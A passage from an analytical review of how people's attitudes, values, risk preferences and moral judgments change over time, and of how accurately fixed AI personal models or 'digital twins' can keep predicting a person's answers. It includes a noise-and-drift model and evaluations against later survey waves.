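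Kiley and Vaisey tested the models on 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times over four years in panels from 2006 to 2014. Overall, the settled-dispositions model fitted the answers better. Most of the apparent change was short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, on high-profile public issues, and in social behaviour such as going to church or belonging to a political party. It was less common in private attitudes, including how liberal or conservative people considered themselves.

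For most attitudes, then, a model loses little accuracy by using a record that is a few years old. It may be less accurate if it relies too heavily on the latest answer. The persistence baseline, which repeats the last known answer, would do worse than a forecast that averages several past answers.

But four years is a short time, and many of the events that might change someone's outlook, such as having children, divorcing or retiring, happen only once or twice in a life. Lersch (2023) argues in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* that researchers have underestimated lasting change because they relied on surveys that follow people for only a few years. Using six long-running surveys that tracked people's attitudes and values, Lersch found strong evidence of lasting change over the life course, which depended partly on people's earlier experiences. These changes were small compared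 with the stable differences between people, and answers fluctuated substantially from year to year. Change varied more among people born more recently.

The two findings are compatible. If only a few percent of people permanently change an attitude in any four-year period, a short panel will barely detect it, but the changes can add up over 30 years. Neither study isolates the basic values that would guide a delegate, such as how someone weighs security against freedom, or loyalty to family against fairness to strangers. Opinions on working mothers or church attendance partly reflect such values, but they also depend on beliefs about the facts and on what friends and neighbours do.

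### Willingness to take risks

A delegate that invests or negotiates for someone needs an estimate of how much risk that person would accept. Such estimates depend heavily on how researchers measure risk preference. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 33 panels with 579,114 respondents. Some measures are people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, some are their reports of how often they do risky things such as smoking or gambling, and others are their choices between gambles in a standardised task.

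| Kind of measure | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 |
| Frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 |
| Choices in tasks | 0.25 |

On these figures, three-quarters of the variation in task choices is noise. The frequency measures ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour. For both kinds of self-report, the correlation between first and later answers fell substantially as the gap grew toward 20 years. Stated willingness was most stable in middle age, much as personality was in the Australian data. Overall, it was somewhat less stable than the Big Five.

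The stability of people's choices in tasks declined less over time, mainly because it was so low to begin with. *Temporal stability of risk preference measures* tested people twice in a laboratory and found that the group's results remained remarkably stable while individuals' results did not. This is the pattern in the swapping column of the first table, and a researcher who checked only the averages would conclude that nothing had changed.

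The measures also correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average across all pairs and around 0.1 or lower between the three kinds of measure. Noise explained very little of this disagreement. Someone who says they love taking risks may drink little and choose the safe option in a lottery task. This is a problem for a delegate even before any drift, because a record full of statements about risk is little help in predicting how the person would choose when money was at stake. Similarly, rich interviews did nothing to improve predictions in the money games of Park and colleagues.

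### The same moral question, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested moral judgments over a much shorter period. They asked people online to decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life they stood to gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work afterwards, and weight. Each session had 60 such pairs, and participants completed up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of patients and facts shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise.

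In one of the hard pairs, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants split almost evenly between them. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that favored the patient they picked more often, so the lowest possible score is 50%. Stability averaged 86% on this pair and was above 99% on easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed. Someone who picks one patient 86% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions about 76% of the time.

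Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, since people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. People were least consistent when their other choices suggested that they saw the two patients' claims as nearly equal. Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case their answers could vary while their values stayed the same.

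Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared what the models would decide across every possible pair of patients. In the larger study:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| An artificial participant who always follows the same rules | 88.6% |

The last row shows how much models would differ just because each learned from only 60 decisions. Even allowing for that, a model trained on someone's Tuesday answers agreed with a model trained on the same person's Thursday answers only about six percentage points more often than with a model of someone else. A delegate trained on one session would therefore make some decisions that its principal would have reversed later that week. Close calls are the most likely to be reversed, but they are also the hardest to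 leave out of the training data, because they are the most informative about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

The samples were small (19 people in the first study and 52 in the second), and the answers didn't affect whether anyone received a kidney. Boerstler and colleagues measured how much moral judgments waver over two weeks, which is too short to detect drift. Measuring drift would require a follow-up of the same people five or ten years later.

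### Judges who moved

Supreme Court justices come closest to that kind of follow-up, because they answer similar moral and legal questions in public for decades, with real consequences. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) examined all 26 justices who had served at least ten terms since 1937 and found that 22 had drifted. Twelve moved left, seven moved right, and three moved in more complicated ways, such as changing direction. Only Stephen Breyer, Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart and Clarence Thomas showed no clear drift.

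Blackmun was among the twelve who moved left, so his reversal on the death penalty was less unusual than it looks. David Souter was probably the justice at the centre of the Court in his first two terms, and later voted much like its most liberal member. Anthony Kennedy moved left early on, then stayed roughly in place from the early 1990s. Sandra Day O'Connor also shifted, and Epstein and colleagues estimate that with her original preferences she would probably not have cast the deciding fifth vote to uphold the University of Michigan Law School's affirmative action programme in 2003.

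Most justices at first behaved as their appointing presidents expected, but began to drift from those expectations before their tenth year. Epstein, Quinn and colleagues show in *On the perils of drawing inferences about Supreme Court justices* that the drift could be large enough for a justice who would vote to restrict privacy rights in their first term to vote against restricting them by the end of their first decade. A model trained on a justice's record only through their first year on the Court would have been a poor guide to the rest of their career.

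These results depend on a statistical method that places each justice on a line from left to right in every term. The method infers positions from who votes with whom, and links justices who never sat together through colleagues they had in common. Because it uses a whole term's votes at a time, a justice's bad mood on the day of one case has little effect. But it assumes that justices' positions change smoothly, and that if all the justices appear to move in the same direction at once, the cases have changed rather than the justices. So it can't detect everyone shifting together, and its estimates of drift measure movement relative to colleagues. *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices* (Farnsworth, 2007) discusses the problem that drift poses for these scores.

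It is hard to know how far the justices' experience applies to other people. A new justice gains power, hears arguments from both sides every week, and no longer answers to a higher court, all of which could encourage a change of mind. But justices also arrive with decades of legal experience and well-developed opinions, so many observers had expected their views to stay the same.

### From slow to fast

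The ordering below is approximate because correlations, votes and switched answers have no common scale. The last two rows are at the bottom because answers vary so much from one occasion to the next, which is not evidence of lasting change.

| What changes | Follow-up | Main finding | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' personality traits | 6 to 30 years | Correlation of 0.56 over six years in medical students; about two-thirds of differences fixed over 12 years in Schimmack's analysis | Few studies follow adults for longer than 30 years |
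| Social and political attitudes | 4 years | Most changes didn't last, according to Kiley and Vaisey | Too short to capture most major life events |
| Values | Long-running panels | Lasting changes real but small beside differences between people, according to Lersch | Mixes values with attitudes |
| Self-reported risk-taking | Up to 20 years | Correlations fall substantially with time, according to Bagaïni and colleagues | Different measures barely agree |
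| Personality from adolescence to old age | 50 to 63 years | Correlation of about 0.3 at 50 years in the data of Damian and colleagues | Only two studies, with different methods |
| Supreme Court justices' positions | 10 years or more | 22 of 26 drifted, according to Epstein and colleagues | An unusual group; measures movement relative to colleagues |
| Risky choices in tasks | Mostly short | About three-quarters of the variation is noise | Too noisy to reveal drift |
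| Moral judgments in close cases | 2 weeks | People departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time, according to Boerstler and colleagues | Small samples, one kind of dilemma, no long follow-up |

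## Noise, drift and how long a fixed model stays useful

People's answers vary from day to day, so a fresh answer from the principal is an imperfect guide to what they think. A model that has learned their usual judgment could be a better guide until that judgment changes. How long the model stays better depends on how noisy the principal's answers are, how fast their judgment drifts, and how accurate the model was at the cutoff. With favourable values for these, it stays better for two or three years. But on survey attitudes, the models researchers have tested so far are a worse guide than a fresh answer even at the cutoff.

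### Models that outperform the judge they copy

The best case for letting a model replace a person comes from studies of expert judgment. Researchers gave an expert a set of cases, recorded the expert's ratings, and fitted a formula to them:

predicted rating = weight 1 × fact 1 + weight 2 × fact 2 + …

In what forecasters call judgmental bootstrapping, researchers choose the weights in a formula that best reproduce an expert's ratings, without looking at how the cases turned out, and then use the formula in the expert's place. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, cites three studies in which the method improved companies' production decisions.

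Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the method on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had seen 861 psychiatric patients' scores on 11 personality scales and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model's. The gain was small, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate 72% of the time.

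*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a similar result from 1971. A University of Oregon admissions committee had rated applicants to a graduate programme in psychology. Its ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students, while a model of the committee reached 0.25. The 0.19 figure is uncertain because the committee's rating scale kept changing, which left only 23 of the 111 students for the comparison.

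The usual explanation is that experts apply their own rules inconsistently. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same patient differently on two days, but a formula never does. If the formula captures everything useful in the expert's judgment, then:

expert's accuracy = model's accuracy × expert's consistency

Consistency here is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 experimental settings. Average accuracy was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their models, and average consistency was 0.80. The equation would give the judges about 0.51, so they did slightly better than expected, probably because they noticed things the models left out. The models' advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise, could learn during the task, or had to work out the relevant facts for themselves.

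Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. The improvement does seem to be small. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found an average gain in correlation of 0.07 across 52 tasks, with a gain of 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts.

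The models' success is also weak evidence that they copied anyone well. Dawes and a colleague took the models for five data sets and replaced their weights with random ones, keeping only whether each fact counted for or against. On average, the random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges. They scored 0.30 on Goldberg's patients and 0.39 on the Oregon students, where the model of the committee had scored 0.25. Weighting every fact equally did better than random weights in all five data sets. A formula can therefore outperform an expert without having learned what is distinctive about that expert's thinking. That is fine for diagnosing patients, but a delegate has to follow one particular person's priorities.

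### When there is no right answer

These studies used a diagnosis or a student's later performance to determine who had judged better, but value judgments have no such outcome to check against. If someone thinks a kidney should go to the patient with an elderly dependent, no later event will prove them wrong, so a model can't be more accurate than they are in the way that Goldberg's models were.

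One reply is to score both the model and the person against the average of the answers the person would give if asked many times, on different days, before their values changed. Any single answer differs randomly from that average, and a model without this noise might come closer to it than a single answer does.

Goldberg reports that, for many common clinical decisions, a simple formula predicts a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's earlier ratings of the same cases would. Such a formula estimates the judge's average rating about as well as one fresh rating does. Suppose the judge's reliability, the correlation between two sets of their ratings of the same cases, is 0.8. One fresh rating then has a correlation of √0.8, or 0.89, with the judge's average. A formula with a correlation of 0.8 with single ratings has a correlation of 0.8 ÷ √0.8 with the average, which is also 0.89.

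A model can therefore come closer than a fresh answer only if it predicts people better than their own earlier answers do. None of the models that Park and colleagues built did this.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also looked separately at four tasks in which the standard was someone's opinion. The gain was 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.25, so it could easily have been zero or negative. Even in these tasks, the standard was other people's opinions, not the judge's own average.

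The reply also implies that every departure from habit is a mistake. Someone who usually favours the patient with more years to live may choose the other one for a good reason that the formula leaves out. When judgments can be compared with an outcome, researchers can check whether such exceptions make them more accurate. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the part of experts' judgments the formulas didn't explain had a correlation of 0.17 with the part of the outcomes they didn't explain, compared with 0.03 for novices. So some of the experts' apparent inconsistency came from knowledge that the formulas left out. Judgments about values have no outcome to check against, so only the person can say whether an exception was a mistake.

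Averaging also leaves a person's consistent biases in place. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that a model will copy any misconception its judges share. The person's average judgment is still a reasonable target for questions that come up often, where a single exception matters less.

### Noise and drift in one equation

Two assumptions are enough to estimate how long a fixed model stays useful. The first is that an answer is the person's current value plus noise:

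y = v + e

Here v is where the person really stands on a question, relative to other people, and e is the effect of mood, distraction or a misread word. The noise averages zero and is unrelated from one occasion to the next. Write σ_v² for the variance of v, which measures how much people's real values differ, and σ_e² for the variance of the noise. In these terms:

reliability = σ_v² ÷ (σ_v² + σ_e²)

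With σ_v² = 1 and σ_e² = 0.25, reliability is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8.

The other assumption is that v drifts over time. Its correlation with its starting value is multiplied by ρ each year, so after t years it is ρ^t. The spread of people's values stays the same.

Two answers given t years apart have only v in common, because the noise is new each time. Their covariance is therefore σ_v²ρ^t. Dividing by the variance of a single answer gives their correlation:

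retest correlation after t years = σ_v²ρ^t ÷ (σ_v² + σ_e²) = reliability × ρ^t

With reliability 0.8 and ρ = 0.97, the correlation after ten years is 0.8 × 0.74, or about 0.59. Noise and drift contribute about equally to the shortfall from 1. A single retest can't separate them, because a reliability of 0.59 with no drift would give the same result.

The formula fits some real data well. *Beyond stability* (Asendorpf, 1992) describes how the psychologist Conley fitted an equation of the same form to 60 long-term studies. For neuroticism, 0.90 × 0.98^t gives correlations of 0.61 after 19 years and 0.36 after 45, close to the observed 0.62 and 0.33. Conley estimated annual stability at 0.98 for extraversion too, but at 0.93 for people's opinions of themselves, mostly their satisfaction with life.

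Reliability is harder to measure than the formula suggests. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* warns that a short-term retest measures it exactly only under assumptions that rarely hold. For example, people who remember their first answers may repeat some of the noise in them, which makes their answers look more reliable than they are.

### The break-even point

Now suppose a personal model learns the principal's value at the cutoff, v₀, with some error b:

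m = v₀ + b

The model keeps giving this answer. Write σ_b² for the variance of b, and assume that b is unrelated to the person's values. After t years, the model's average squared error is:

average of (m − v_t)² = σ_b² + σ_v² + σ_v² − 2σ_v²ρ^t = σ_b² + 2σ_v²(1 − ρ^t)

The first term is the model's error at the cutoff, and the rest is the error that drift has added. A fresh answer from the principal contains no drift, only noise, so its average squared error is σ_e². The model is the better guide as long as:

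σ_b² + 2σ_v²(1 − ρ^t) < σ_e²

If σ_v² = 1, σ_e² = 0.25 and σ_b² = 0.10, drift can add 0.15 to the model's error before the model falls behind. That happens when ρ^t drops to 0.925, after about 2.6 years at ρ = 0.97 and about four months at ρ = 0.80.

| Model's error at the cutoff (σ_b²) | ρ = 0.97 | ρ = 0.93 | ρ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 4.4 years | 1.8 years | 7 months |
| 0.10 | 2.6 years | 1.1 years | 4 months |
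| 0.20 | 10 months | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| 0.60 | never | never | never |

These periods are short for someone so stable. At the break-even point in the second row, the principal's values still correlate at 0.925 with those at the cutoff, which most psychologists would call very high stability. After ten years at ρ = 0.97, the model's error is 0.63, two and a half times that of a fresh answer.

The result doesn't depend much on using raw predictions. It falls from 2.6 years to about 2.1 if both the model's answer and the fresh answer are pulled toward the population average, each by the amount that minimises its error.

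The model's advantage depends on comparing it with only one answer. The average of three answers, given on separate occasions close together, has an error of 0.25 ÷ 3, or 0.08, which is lower than that of a model with an error of 0.10 from the first day. Similarly, Goldberg found that the average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model. A model of that average scored only 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise that modelling would have removed.

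### When the model starts behind

In the last row of the table, the model's error at the cutoff is already larger than the noise in a fresh answer. Drift only adds to that error, so the model is never more accurate than a fresh answer, however stable the principal is.

On survey attitudes, today's personal models seem to be less accurate than asking the person again, even on the day the record ends. After correction for noise, the models that Park and colleagues gave both interviews and survey answers had a correlation of 0.74 with people's answers. Even with the best possible scaling, that leaves a squared error of 1 − 0.74², or 0.45. The noise correction raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.74, which implies that the participants' answers had a reliability of at least (0.64 ÷ 0.74)², or 0.75. A fresh answer would therefore have a squared error of no more than about 0.34, which is lower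 than the models' error.

For such models, present error matters more than drift for a long time. If σ_b² is 0.6 and ρ is 0.97, drift takes nearly 12 years to add as much error as the model had at the start. If σ_b² is 0.10 instead, it takes about 20 months. Drift will therefore account for a larger share of the error as models improve. For now, a builder with a poor model of someone who changes slowly would gain more by asking about topics missing from the record than by repeating old questions.

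A model can also outperform one of a person's own choices simply because single choices are noisy. Bagaïni and colleagues put the reliability of risky choices in tasks at 0.25, which makes σ_e² equal to 3 when σ_v² is 1. Predicting the population average for everyone has a mean squared error of only 1, so a formula that uses no information about the person would estimate their underlying attitude to risk more accurately than one of their own choices does. This is a reason to observe several choices, but it doesn't make the formula a good substitute for the person.

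### Where the equations mislead

Under these equations, ρ^t approaches zero, so values eventually lose all connection with their earlier state. *Patterns of Continuity* (Fraley and Roberts, 2005) shows that the same retest correlations for adults can fit either a curve that falls to zero or one that levels off at about 0.55. In the paper's own data on neuroticism, which start in infancy, the correlations level off at roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

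Compared with steady drift, drift that levels off makes a model less accurate at first but more accurate in the long run. On Schimmack's estimates of how much of personality is fixed and how fast the rest fades, a model with a starting error of 0.10 would fall behind a fresh answer after about ten months, compared with 2.6 years under steady drift at ρ = 0.97. But its error would never exceed about 0.77, whereas under steady drift it would pass 1.0 by the twentieth year.

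Sudden conversions make the average break-even point misleading. Asendorpf gives an example of two groups with the same retest correlation, 0.49. In one, two of the six people depart sharply from the pattern of the rest, while in the other everyone departs from it a little. Suppose that each year 3% of people swap their view on some question for an unrelated one and nobody else changes at all. The correlation still falls at ρ = 0.97, and the average break-even point is still 2.6 years. By then, though, about 92% of the models are as accurate as they were at the start, and the rest, which would include a model of a principal like Blackmun, are badly wrong.

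New questions raise σ_b² above its measured value, because builders measure a model's error on questions they already have answers to. The models that Park and colleagues built, for instance, did far worse on money games than on survey attitudes. A model with a break-even point of two years on familiar questions may have none on a question about a technology or a law that didn't exist at the cutoff. Dawes made a related point, that experts' special skill is knowing "what to look for". A person has to notice that a new fact matters, because a formula can weigh only the facts it is given.

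The equations also treat drift as random, although people often change their minds for reasons. Reasons that reach many people at once can move them all in the same direction, and ρ, like any correlation, doesn't measure that shared shift. A shared shift of 0.4 standard deviations adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the squared error, which is enough on its own to put the model with a starting error of 0.10 behind. But a model that has learned how its principal weighs reasons could follow some of these changes if someone gave it the new facts, as with the man who stopped buying a brand of eggs.

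## Tests against the same people's later answers

A researcher can directly test whether a personal model keeps up with changes in a person's answers by building it from answers the person gave before a cutoff, asking the person again months or years later, and comparing the model's predictions with the new answers. Tests against answers from the same period can't show this, including the one behind the 71.7% accuracy that *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* cites for models built on Twin-2K-500. In the most careful test against later answers so far, the models predicted how the answers of groups would shift but were barely able to predict which individuals would change theirs.

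### Why high accuracy can mean little

Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and five years later 800 of them give the same answer. The persistence baseline, which repeats each person's old answer, is right 80% of the time, so a personal model that also scores 80% may only be copying the old answers.

| Method | People it expects to switch | How many of them do | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
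| Persistence baseline | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Picks 100 people at random | 100 | 20 | 74% |
| Picks 100 people with some insight | 100 | 60 | 82% |
| Picks 200 people with less certainty | 200 | 100 | 80% |

The method in the last row is no more accurate than copying people's earlier answers, yet it identifies half of the people who changed theirs. Its accuracy score doesn't reflect this because each wrongly predicted switch cancels out a correct one. On a yes-or-no question, predicting a switch improves expected accuracy only when the person is more likely than not to switch, and few people ever are. A model tuned for accuracy will therefore predict almost no change. To learn whether a model tracks how people's answers change, researchers have to score its predictions of change separately.

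Some of the 200 switches would also be noise, so a five-year test needs a short-term retest for comparison. Only switching above the short-term rate is evidence of drift.

### Dutch answers from before and after 2023

The LISS panel repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households. Its core questions, on subjects such as health, politics and values, come back in wave after wave, while other surveys run only once. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personal models from answers given before 2023 and scored them on what the same people said afterwards, with 500 people in each of two tasks. In one task, the record was a person's answers to the one-off surveys, and the models had to predict that person's answers to the core questions in 2023. The results for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, were:

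| Information about the person | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 47.8% |
| 34 background facts, such as age and income | 50.7% |
| Background facts and a summary of past answers | 52.1% |
| The same, plus the past answers closest in meaning to the question | 53.1% |

Giving the model a person's whole history of one-off surveys improved its result by only 2.4 points over background facts alone. Jia and colleagues tested three language models and found little difference between them. The best result was 53.6%.

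These scores are far below the 72.8% that Park and colleagues reached on American survey questions, but the passage of time isn't necessarily the reason. The Dutch models had to answer questions for a later date and on different subjects from those in their records. Either difference could have caused the errors. The best predictor of whether a model would get an answer right was how much people's answers to that question varied, which would matter just as much if no time had passed. The models also did worst on people with uncommon answers.

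Because the core questions recur, many respondents had presumably answered the same ones before 2023. Using those earlier answers as predictions would have given a persistence baseline. The main results instead compare the models with a language model given no information about the person, which is much easier to beat.

### Eight weeks in the autumn of 2026

In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) do include the baseline in their test of ConsumerSim, a system they built to forecast consumer confidence by simulating many households. To see whether it could follow real people, they asked 1,034 American adults the same five questions three times, four weeks apart, between September and November 2026. The questions covered their own finances, the outlook for business, and whether it was a good time to buy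 large household goods. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance. The language model's training data ended before the survey began, so the test avoided the hindsight problem that would undermine a test on Blackmun.

ConsumerSim is the persistence baseline with an adjustment for news. Each simulated person starts with the real person's September answers and keeps them unless the news gives a reason to change them. The language model reads two undated bundles of headlines and economic figures, from about a month apart, in random order. It judges which looks better for someone in this person's position, and whether the difference is large or small. An answer has a base probability of 30% of changing if the difference is large, and about 2% if it is small.

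Participants' earlier answers were a strong baseline for predicting their later ones. Depending on the question, 68% to 85% of participants gave exactly the same answer four weeks later, and on questions with three options fewer than 4% switched between favourable and unfavourable. The first four weeks were fairly quiet, but the next four included a fall in share prices and the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress.

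Lin and colleagues then compared how the gaps between groups changed over the eight weeks, using 14 pairs of groups such as Democrats and Republicans, or people with and without shares. Predicted and observed changes correlated at 0.93, and ConsumerSim got the direction right for 13 of the 14 pairs. Much of that correlation came from the three pairs that involved party, and without them it was 0.77. Predictions can also correlate well with observed changes and still be the wrong size. Democrats' confidence rose by 11.2 points relative to Republicans', but ConsumerSim predicted 18.3, overstating how much reactions differed by party. Park and colleagues' models similarly exaggerated how closely people's attitudes follow their ideology.

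### Who changed, and who merely bounced back

Predictions of individual change are harder to evaluate, because people who start out unusually confident tend to be less confident the next time. Their first score was high partly because they were in a good mood, and it had less room to rise. A model could predict the drop from the first score alone, with no insight into the person.

Lin and colleagues removed this effect with a partial correlation, which measures whether predicted and actual changes go together among people who started at the same level. Write p for the predicted change, a for the actual change and s for the starting score. Then:

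partial correlation = (r_pa − r_ps × r_as) ÷ √((1 − r_ps²) × (1 − r_as²))

If predicted and actual changes correlate at 0.30, and each correlates at −0.5 with the starting score, then the partial correlation controlling for the starting score is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.07, so nearly all the apparent success came from the starting score.

Similarly, in the survey, the plain correlation between predicted and actual individual change was about 0.30, but the partial correlation, which allows for where people started, was 0.089. Squaring the partial correlation gives 0.008, so ConsumerSim explained less than 1% of the remaining variation in change.

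A correlation this small could be luck, so the researchers ran a placebo test. They sorted participants into five groups by starting confidence and shuffled the predictions within each group, so each person got a prediction made for someone else who had started at a similar level. They did this 1,000 times. The real pairing produced a higher partial correlation than 999 of the shuffled ones, so the model's predictions did contain some information about who would change, though very little.

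The language model's useful information seems to have been about how people react to news. The partial correlation was 0.005 over the quiet first month and 0.059 over the eventful second one. Over the full eight weeks, it was 0.107 among people who followed economic news at least weekly and about zero among the rest. Giving the language model each person's levels of optimism, pessimism and financial worry lowered the overall partial correlation from 0.089 to 0.040, although a conventional statistical method trained on other participants' later answers got useful information from the same traits.

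The sizes of the errors show a similar pattern. The error here is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. Moving one answer by one step, say from neutral to favourable, changes the index by about 15 points.

| Method of predicting a person's change over eight weeks | Error in points |
|---|---|
| No change (persistence baseline) | 29.10 |
| ConsumerSim | 27.72 |
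| Statistical method using demographics and finances | 25.43 |
| Pulling every score toward the average | 25.14 |
| Statistical method that also uses psychological traits | 24.93 |

ConsumerSim reduced the baseline's error by 5%, while pulling everyone's answers toward the average reduced it by 14%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ConsumerSim, because the last three methods learned from other participants' later answers, including how far confidence had shifted across the whole panel. But any earlier survey that asked people twice could show a builder roughly how far to pull. When answers are noisy, a method can easily beat the persistence baseline without understanding the person, so researchers should also report the error from pulling answers toward the average.

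Consumer confidence is also a favourable case for a model because it consists mostly of beliefs about money and the economy, and the news that changes those beliefs is public. Someone may come to care more about family than salary for reasons that never appear in public news. About half of the September respondents had also dropped out by November, and people whose lives had changed a lot may have been more likely to leave.

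### Predicting answers from 2019

A much longer test uses Americans' Changing Lives, a survey that questioned the same people in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) gave language models a person's answers from earlier waves and asked them to predict that person's answer to a question in 2019. The earlier answers included the person's previous answers to the same question.

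One of their sample prompts shows why this is difficult. It describes someone who went to religious services less than once a month in 1989 and 1994, about once a month in 2001, and less than once a month again in 2011 and 2019. The same person talked on the telephone with friends or relatives two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994, then once a day in 2001 and 2011. The model has to work out from four earlier answers whether a change is temporary, as it seems to be for the religious services, or lasting, as it seems to be for the telephone calls.

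The best of the 35 models got 65% of the answers right. Whether that is good depends on how many people repeated their 2011 answers. If 70% did, copying those answers would have been more accurate than using the model. Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining another five points through scale alone would take over 1,000 times as much computing power in training, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. Accuracy rose faster with scale on most of their other tasks, which involved opinion surveys and psychology experiments.

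This forecast may not hold for current systems. The models were open, had at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. The researchers say their results don't predict how frontier reasoning models will do. The survey also mixes attitudes with plain facts, such as whether a respondent's spouse finished high school, so the 65% doesn't measure how well models track changing values.

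### Telling the model what year it is

Perhaps a builder could avoid collecting new answers by telling an old model today's date. The evidence suggests that this does very little.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tests the idea on COVID-Dynamic, a study that surveyed Americans in 16 waves from April 2020 to January 2021. For the August 2020 wave, the researchers used the same personal records and questions throughout and changed only the information about the time in the prompt. Some prompts gave the correct date, and others gave no date or added an account of the pandemic so far. Others described an invented "BEIGUO pandemic", sometimes with a past or future date. When asked, the models usually identified the date and events they had been given. Yet for three of the four language models, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point across all versions. The fourth,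 gpt-oss-120b, did worse with a past date or the invented pandemic. Adding the true date and context to the prompts for all 16 waves did not consistently improve accuracy.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each record came from the same wave as the answers the models had to predict. The record already reflected the mood of that month, so the date added little information. A good model might also ignore a false date that the rest of the record contradicts. A better test would combine an old record with a new date.

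In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with whole countries. They collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022, each pair showing how people in one country answered the same question in two different years. Six language models predicted what percentage of the population chose each option in each year. The researchers scored each model only on the 75% of questions where the prediction it made without being given a year came closest to some year's real answers, so that a lack of information about a country wouldn't count against the model.

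The models' predictions for the two years were generally too similar. When opinion had shifted at least moderately, both predictions were closer to the real results from just one of the years in 80% to 87% of cases, and each was closest to its own year's results in only 9% to 15%. Depending on the model, 10% to 56% of predictions for shifted opinions were identical for the two years. Where the models did predict a change, they tended to get its direction right when the real shift was large. However, they underestimated its size and captured a smaller share of larger shifts.

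Democracy was among the topics the models predicted worst. In Bangladesh, for instance, the share of people who called army rule a very bad way to govern fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. Across countries, the models predicted both years well for 71% of the democracy questions where opinion was stable, but for only 17% of those where it had changed a lot. Naming the year in the prompt made predictions worse about as often as it made them better, although naming the older year helped when opinion had changed dramatically. When the prompt named no year, the predictions were closest to the most recent survey less than half the time. Saha and colleagues cite a concurrent study that used a different measure of national culture and likewise found that language models captured only part of the change.

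None of this evidence is about individuals. A country's opinions can shift without individuals changing their minds, so a model could miss the shift and still be right about a particular person. But a model of one person relies on a language model to fill in what that person's record leaves out. If the language model portrays 2010 and 2022 in nearly the same way, it will fill those gaps in much the same way whatever the date.

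ConsumerSim got around this by asking the language model to compare two sets of news. In an earlier test on historical data, Lin and colleagues had the simulated households rate a single month directly, and the forecast error rose from 3.8 to 24.5 points because the answers reflected the language model's general impressions of the past. Comparing two sets of news avoided most of that error. Language models seem to be better at judging whether a piece of news would raise or lower a person's rating than at knowing how people would have rated a given month. Someone updating an old model would therefore probably do better to tell it what has happened since the cutoff and ask how that would affect the principal than to give it the date.

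### Changes of opinion that never happened

A simulated person can also appear to change their mind when asked the same question twice, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer and often picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "agree" a 90% probability and "disagree" 10%, two answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared how often real and simulated respondents changed their answers, using a survey on subjects such as climate policy and taxes that most of the real respondents took again ten days later. The real respondents moved to the other side of an issue 8.1% of the time. Simulated respondents based on Qwen3.8-27B did so 14.9% to 18.1% of the time under seven common ways of setting them up, some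 of which add randomness or life stories to make the population more varied. A researcher who ran such a simulation twice would report about twice as much opinion change as occurred among the real respondents.

With another language model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, simulated people switched less often than real people under nearly every method. The method that Bang and colleagues propose gives each simulated person lasting quirks of opinion and makes the answers less random. Its switching rate was 7.4% on Qwen, close to the human rate, but only 0.4% on Gemma. How often a simulated person switches therefore depends heavily on the language model and its settings.

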